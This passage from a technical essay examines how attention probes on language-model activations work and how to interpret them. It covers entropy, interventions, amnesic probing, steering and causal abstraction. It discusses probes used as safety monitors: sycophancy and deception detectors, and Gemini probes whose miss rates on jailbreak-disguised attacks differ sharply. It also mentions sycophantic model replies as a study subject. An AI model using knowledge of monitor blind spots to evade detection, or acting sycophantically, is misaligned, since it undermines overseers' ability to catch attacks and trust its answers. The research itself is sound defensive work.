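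In other cases, attention probes may do better because they compute something themselves. On a dataset of moral judgements, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe scored 0.94, while earlier work on the same model had reported 0.86. They suggest that the small neural network before the probe's attention step may explain the difference. If so, the probe gained partly by combining features that the model had left separate within an activation. It is also unclear whether gains from extra heads come from reading or computing, since several heads can find more of the relevant tokens or multiply features of different tokens.

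An attention probe can also beat simpler probes by detecting a surface cue. In the sycophancy experiment, a probe might detect only that the reply repeats the user's claim. The researchers made this cue less reliable by including honest agreement with true claims, which made up 29 percent of the non-sycophantic examples, but they did not measure how well the probes separated honest from sycophantic agreement. A probe that detected only repetition would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71 percent that contradict the user and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The attention probe scored 0.974, so repetition alone cannot explain its result. On claims about arithmetic, which the probes had not seen in training, the best probe of any kind scored 0.879. If honest agreement was about as common there, that is barely better than a probe that detects only repetition would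 score.

When an attention probe does worse than a simpler probe, the result is no easier to interpret than when it does better. Bakker and Louizos's attention probes improved when the rare class received more weight, without any change to the language model. Whichever probe does better, researchers therefore need to tune each probe separately, vary the amount of training data, and run both probes on the word embeddings. The top-token test then helps to show whether the attention probe finds one informative token or combines several.

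### Attention weights and their entropy

An attention probe's weights show which tokens it used, and their entropy summarises how concentrated they are. For weights w₁ to wₙ, the entropy is −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ. EleutherAI divided this by log n, the entropy of equal weights, so that texts of different lengths could be compared. The ratio is 1 for mean pooling and 0 when one token has all the weight. For "arrived broken today", with weights of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, it is 0.48.

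A low ratio is consistent with a property located at a single position that varies between inputs, but the model may not have finished computing the property there. In the earlier polarity example, the head put 98 percent of its weight on one token and still had to multiply relevance by polarity itself. A high ratio is also inconclusive, because the probe may be averaging many noisy copies of an answer the model has already computed.

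Entropy is more informative alongside a test of whether the weights matter. *Attention, Please!* replaced each query's weights in turn with equal weights and measured how much accuracy fell. The queries that mattered most had low entropy and put more of their weight inside the box that human labellers had drawn around the object. In EleutherAI's experiments, probes with more heads spread their weight more evenly and were mostly more accurate. The two findings are compatible, since the first compares queries within a probe and the second compares whole probes, but they mean that low entropy doesn't generally indicate a good probe.

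EleutherAI also published the texts that activated each single-head probe most strongly, with the attention weights marked. In short biographies, its probe picked out gendered words. Those are the right words to use if the label is the person's gender, but a shortcut if it is the person's occupation, and researchers use this dataset to study that bias. In one example from the sycophancy experiment, the attention probe put 38 percent of its weight on the word that repeated the user's answer. An honest agreement would have the same word in the same place, so we can't tell from the weights whether the probe tracks dishonesty or repetition.

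### Detecting a property and crediting the model

Someone who runs a monitor cares about missed attacks, false alarms and cost. Kramár and colleagues' best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model judges of similar accuracy, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. If a probe combines clues that the model had not combined, the monitor catches more attacks.

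A monitor still needs a text-only baseline to show whether the probe is worth running. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should test every new probe against a classifier that sees only the text, using prompts without words that give away the answer. McKenzie and colleagues removed training messages that a word-count classifier could label too easily, and compared their probes with language models that read the text. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent on harmless cases, their best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes messages and the best language model caught 55 percent. Even so, the probe was attractive as a first filter that takes little compute and passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

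The main reply is that a detector has to keep working on new inputs, and whether it does may depend on where the computation happens. A probe that reads the model's own conclusion benefits from the model's ability to recognise an attack in unfamiliar wording, whereas a probe that has learned its own rule for combining clues depends on those clues appearing in the same way again. The results for high-stakes messages fit this argument, since attention probes did slightly better on synthetic text but worse than mean pooling on real conversations. However, one reversal of about 0.02 is weak evidence.

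In the Gemini results, by contrast, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70 percent of attacks disguised with known jailbreak techniques, while the attention probe missed 2 percent, even though the linear probe can do the least computing of its own. The attention probe failed on long prompts, but windowing fixed this without any long training examples, so the failure did not come from learning the wrong clues. Simplicity makes a probe's result easier to attribute to the language model, but it does not guarantee that the probe will generalise.

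Whether a probe reads a property or computes it matters more when the property concerns the model. Experts can check a cyberattack detector without knowing how it works, because they can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for a cyberattack. But whether a model is lying depends on what the model represents as true, and a probe could score well by recognising phrases common in deceptive training examples, without detecting any lie. Trusting a lie detector's alarm therefore requires evidence that it reflects something in the model.

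## Does the model itself use what the probe reads?

If a probe built like an attention head can extract a property, one of the model's own heads could extract it too. Testing whether any head does so requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

### A probe built like part of the model

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe measuring how much information a component could extract should have exactly the same architecture as that component. The theory of V-information leaves open the choice of V, the family of allowed probes, and this principle gives a reason for a particular choice. Linear probes are a special case, right for the activations that feed a language model's last step, because that step is a linear map followed by a softmax.

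They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that take in several tokens at once, and asked how much grammar a head could use when it computes its weights. Their head-mirroring probe has a key matrix K and a query matrix Q, each of which turns an activation into 64 numbers, as in BERT's own heads. For words i and j, it computes

αᵢⱼ = (K xᵢ)·(Q xⱼ) and wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αᵢₖ)

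The weight wᵢⱼ is the probe's estimate that word j governs word i. The target is the sentence's whole dependency tree, in which one word attaches to a "root" and every other word attaches to the word that governs it. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

For example, in the sentence "Dogs bark", "dogs" might give a weight of 0.8 to "bark" and 0.2 to the root, while "bark" gives 0.7 to the root and 0.3 to "dogs". The correct tree has "bark" under the root and "dogs" under "bark", so its score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The only other tree scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The correct tree therefore has a probability of 0.56/0.62 = 0.90, which leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty.

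Pimentel and colleagues used a stronger neural parser to estimate that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the head-mirroring probe extracted most of that.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe extracted far less from an untrained model with BERT's architecture, so training had made the syntax accessible to an attention head. A version that used one matrix for both K and Q, as earlier syntax probes did, recovered only 23 bits. So a probe that is simpler than the component can underestimate the information available to the component.

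They then left out the trained probe and used the weights that BERT's own heads compute. None of the heads closely followed the syntax trees. Several heads may each cover some of the links, which a test of one head at a time would miss. But the experiment doesn't establish whether BERT uses the syntax at all, because a component may extract less than it could.

### From attention heads to attention probes

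As far as capacity goes, the principle favours attention probes over linear ones, because transformers also gather information across positions by attention. An attention probe on layer 20 computes softmax weights over the text and takes a weighted sum, and a head in layer 21 could do the same at the last position. The head's query would depend on the activation at that position, but it could match the probe's fixed query if some feature of that activation were the same for every prompt, as might happen when every prompt ends with the same template tokens.

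So a one-head attention probe does little that the next layer couldn't do. This answers the objection that such probes are too powerful to be relevant to the model, but it does not show that the probe reads the property rather than computing it. If the next layer would have to multiply two features to get the property, as in the polarity example, the model has not yet computed it at layer 20.

The match also depends on the layer. After the last layer, the model has no more attention heads and converts the final token's activation directly into next-token scores. An attention probe on the last layer's activations therefore has no counterpart in the model, so by this principle a linear probe on the final token is the better choice.

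The number of heads doesn't match either. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer, followed by a feed-forward network that can multiply their outputs, so a one-head probe underestimates what a whole layer could extract. Some probes also have features that a standard transformer lacks, such as the hard maximum and the ten-token windows in the Gemini probes, and the principle gives no reason to prefer these features.

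An attention probe differs from a model's own attention heads most in its training. The probe learns its query from labels, while the model learns its queries by predicting text. In BERT, a probe shaped like an attention head and trained on syntax trees recovered 90 percent of the information, but none of the model's own heads, which were trained on text, produced anything close to a tree.

### How models move information between positions

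Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tracked one hidden variable, the language of a passage, through Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Each prompt began with a table that matched four languages to letters, such as Japanese to K and Swedish to V, followed by a passage in one of those languages. In the main condition, the model had to give the letter for the passage's language, so it had to identify the language without naming it. The control condition used the same table and passage but asked whether the passage contained a question mark.

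A single linear probe at the end of the prompt identified the language with 57.5 percent accuracy in the control and up to 80.8 percent when the question asked for the language directly. Guessing among the 20 languages would give 5 percent. The probe could therefore read the language there even when the model did not need it.

To find the layer at which information about the passage's language reaches the end of the prompt, Mazaheri copied activations there from a run on a passage in another language. A lens, a linear map derived from the model, turned the activation a few layers later into a ranking of the vocabulary. Copying at layer 39 moved the ranking towards the other language at least 17 times as much as copying anywhere below a band of layers just past the middle of the model. The attention heads' output alone produced 85 percent of that shift, and the feed-forward network's output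 worked against it. In the control condition, the attention output at layer 39 produced a shift a sixteenth as large.

The copied activations also changed the model's answers. Suppose the model reads a Japanese passage with activations copied from a run on a Swedish passage. If those activations carry the language, the model should answer V, the letter for Swedish in its own table, even though the Swedish run used a different table. With copies at layers 39 to 45, the model gave this predicted letter 23 to 40 percentage points more often than the average for the other wrong letters. At layer 33 and below, it gave the predicted letter no more often than the others. This is good evidence that the activations carried the language and not only a finished answer, because the model had to look the language up in a new table.

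The copying also lowered the model's accuracy on its original question from 92 percent to about 55 percent at layers 39 and 42. The sharp peak at layer 39 disappears if one measures the shift in percentile rank, which hardly distinguishes the first word from the twenty-fifth. Copying activations from the passage itself produced no shift, so Mazaheri located where the variable arrives but not the route it takes.

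An attention probe trained on the whole prompt at layer 20 would probably identify the language easily from the words of the passage. But the probe would gather that information itself, about 19 layers before the model moves it to the position where it is needed to answer the question. The probe's success would therefore not be evidence of whether the model had used the language.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied a case in which models spread their working over many positions. The researchers put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and the word "Answer:". This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. Without dots, the answer position put up to 15.8 percent of its attention on the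 question. With dots, this fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, and 13 to 18 percent went to the dots, which attended to the question.

They then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the keys and values at the dots, which later attention heads read, from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking. For the systems of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. The model gave the first question's answer in only 13 percent and 6.4 percent of cases, respectively. The dots therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it, and the model could still attend to its original question.

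The model's intermediate work was mostly at particular dots. In questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was easiest to decode at early dots and the second at later ones. Copying all the dots raised the other question's answer by 70 places. Copying only the 12 dots where the first number was often decodable raised it by 65, and copying the other 41 raised it by 12.

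When DeepSeek got such a question wrong, both numbers could still be decoded from the dots, but their sum could not. The model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them. A two-head attention probe might do the addition itself, because each head could read one number and the probe sums its heads' outputs. If the activations encode the size of each number along a direction, the probe could report the correct sum even though the model never computed it. Brauer and colleagues' decoding avoids this problem because it applies the model's final conversion into token scores to each activation separately and trains nothing on the answers.

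### Properties that a model encodes but does not need

A model can also encode a property that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. They then trained probes on sentences of both tenses to detect tense from the networks' sentence vectors.

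In the networks that averaged their activations over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8 percent after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after training on an equally large mixed set. Chance is 50 percent. The scores for whether the subject was singular or plural were also close, at 78.8 and 79.5 percent.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy on tense dropped to about 63 percent, but it still made no difference whether the training set included both tenses.

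In a synthetic version, the networks decided whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this information.

The problem is worse for attention probes. The networks had to carry the letter c into a single vector for a probe to find it, but an attention probe receives every position, so it could find c at the token where it occurs even if the model did nothing with it afterwards.

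### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make its predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT with iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses from every activation, and repeats this with a new probe until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. The paper applied the method to BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions, and then had BERT predict words from the result. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94 percent, which is high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.

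| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
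| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe's accuracy on a property was almost unrelated to how much removing that property hurt BERT's word prediction. The probe could easily read phrase boundaries, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without them. The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for broad parts of speech. Removing them lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 4. The first row is much weaker evidence, because the method deleted 738 of 768 dimensions and random deletion did nearly as much harm.

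These results apply only to the last layer. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries did lower its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, more than the random deletions did.

Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows why this cannot establish whether a model needs the property. Suppose an activation holds the same yes-or-no fact in two coordinates and the probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read the fact from the second. The model's accuracy falls sharply if the model also reads the first coordinate and stays the same if it reads the second. The fact is still present in both cases, so neither outcome shows what would happen without it.

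The paper found this in small models that track parity, permutations or the depth of nested brackets. A probe refitted after the deletion recovered its accuracy, for example scoring 98.8 percent where the original had scored 98.7. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 percent of the models' accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole set of readable directions removed 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9 percent. The models therefore relied on this information, and the small effect of deleting one direction was misleading.

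In one training run, however, the method removed the linearly readable parity completely, and the model still solved the task. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, and in the larger pretrained models it brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

The paper also found that the layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where the model most uses the property. In a 12-layer model that tracked brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Researchers who train an attention probe at every layer and intervene only at the most accurate one could therefore miss the layer where the model most uses the property.

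For an attention probe, the deletion has to cover every position, since other tokens may hold copies of the property. Checking that the deletion worked requires a new attention probe, because a linear probe at one position could fail even when the property can still be read from the sequence as a whole.

Even a thorough deletion may remove only one of the features used to compute a property. In the polarity example, a probe combines relevance and polarity to judge a review. Deleting polarity from every activation would make the probe fail, along with any model that uses polarity to judge the review in a later layer. The model's failure would show that it needs polarity, but not that it had already combined polarity with relevance at the probed layer.

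### Steering with an attention probe

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activations instead of deleting one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an attention probe's value vector. For comparison, it also steers with the weights of a mean-pooled linear probe and with the difference between the average activations of the two classes. It scales each direction so that one unit moves the average activation of one class to that of the other, then adds it to every token's activations in five consecutive layers.

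It measures the effect of steering in two ways. In the first, Llama reads a transcript with steered activations and judges whether the assistant in it showed the behaviour. A score of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as switching to transcripts that show the behaviour. In the second, Llama writes its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rates how strongly the reply shows the behaviour.

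On real conversations with high or low stakes, steering two units along the difference between averages moved Llama's judgement by 1.34, compared with 0.68 for the value vector and 0.32 for the linear probe's weights. The order was the same for deception, but for sycophancy the value vector did best. On claims about arithmetic, the judgement rose steadily from −1.28 at minus two units to 0.77 at plus two, while the linear probe's weights had almost no effect.

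The paper suggests that the value vector did better because the attention probe had learned to weight the word that usually separates the two kinds of reply. This is plausible, but the study didn't steer with a direction from the last token, which might have worked just as well.

The value vector barely changed the sycophancy of Llama's own replies. Adding one unit of the difference between averages raised the rated sycophancy of the replies on arithmetic to 9.4 out of 10 and made them much less coherent, but it lowered Llama's judgement that a transcript was sycophantic. So evidence that a direction affects how a model judges a behaviour does not show that the direction controls the behaviour. Each rating averaged only 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human ones.

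This experiment tests the attention probe's value vector but not its query, because steering adds the value vector equally to every token. To test whether the query gives most weight to the tokens the model itself uses, one could add the vector only at the tokens with the most weight, then at the same number of other tokens, and compare the effects.

A failure to steer is weak evidence that the model ignores the property. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. None of the seven methods tried for deriving a steering direction consistently changed the model's success on new questions, although the evaluations were small. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with correctness, or the directions may have been poor tools for changing it. Successful steering can also mislead.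 *Refit the Probe* cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, in which an intervention changed the output as if it had altered a feature, but worked through a normally dormant pathway.

### When the intervention does the computing

An intervention can have the same fault as a complex probe. Researchers use causal abstraction, for example, to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They train a reversible map that turns activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold one of the algorithm's intermediate variables. They replace those coordinates with the ones from a run on another input, reverse the map, and let the network finish. If the output usually matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

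Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Some map will then match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
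- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations still identify the inputs, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and substitute an activation that makes the network give that answer.

In their experiments, the test also succeeded on networks that could not do the task, which goes beyond the theorem. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training finished.

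This leaves researchers with a dilemma, because linear maps can miss information that a model stores in another form, while flexible maps find algorithms even in networks that have learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who use probes were already divided over the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They also caution that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Their trained maps did work on held-out examples, though, so the problem also arises in practice.

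The objection does not apply to the experiments on languages and on dots, because copying whole activations, or keys and values, requires no trained map. Copying is less precise, though, because a copied activation also carries everything else that the other run computed. To measure how much of the effect was due to the language, Mazaheri removed the lens's direction for the other language from the copied activations. This made the predicted answers 19 to 46 percent less frequent, while removing a random direction of the same strength changed almost nothing. At least half of the effect therefore came from something Mazaheri did not identify.

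A similar test would suit attention probes. Researchers could copy activations only at the positions the probe weights most, then copy activations at the same number of other positions, much as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. If the question also made the model use the property in a new way, as Mazaheri's tables did, and the model's answer changed to the predicted one, that would show that the model uses the information at those positions.
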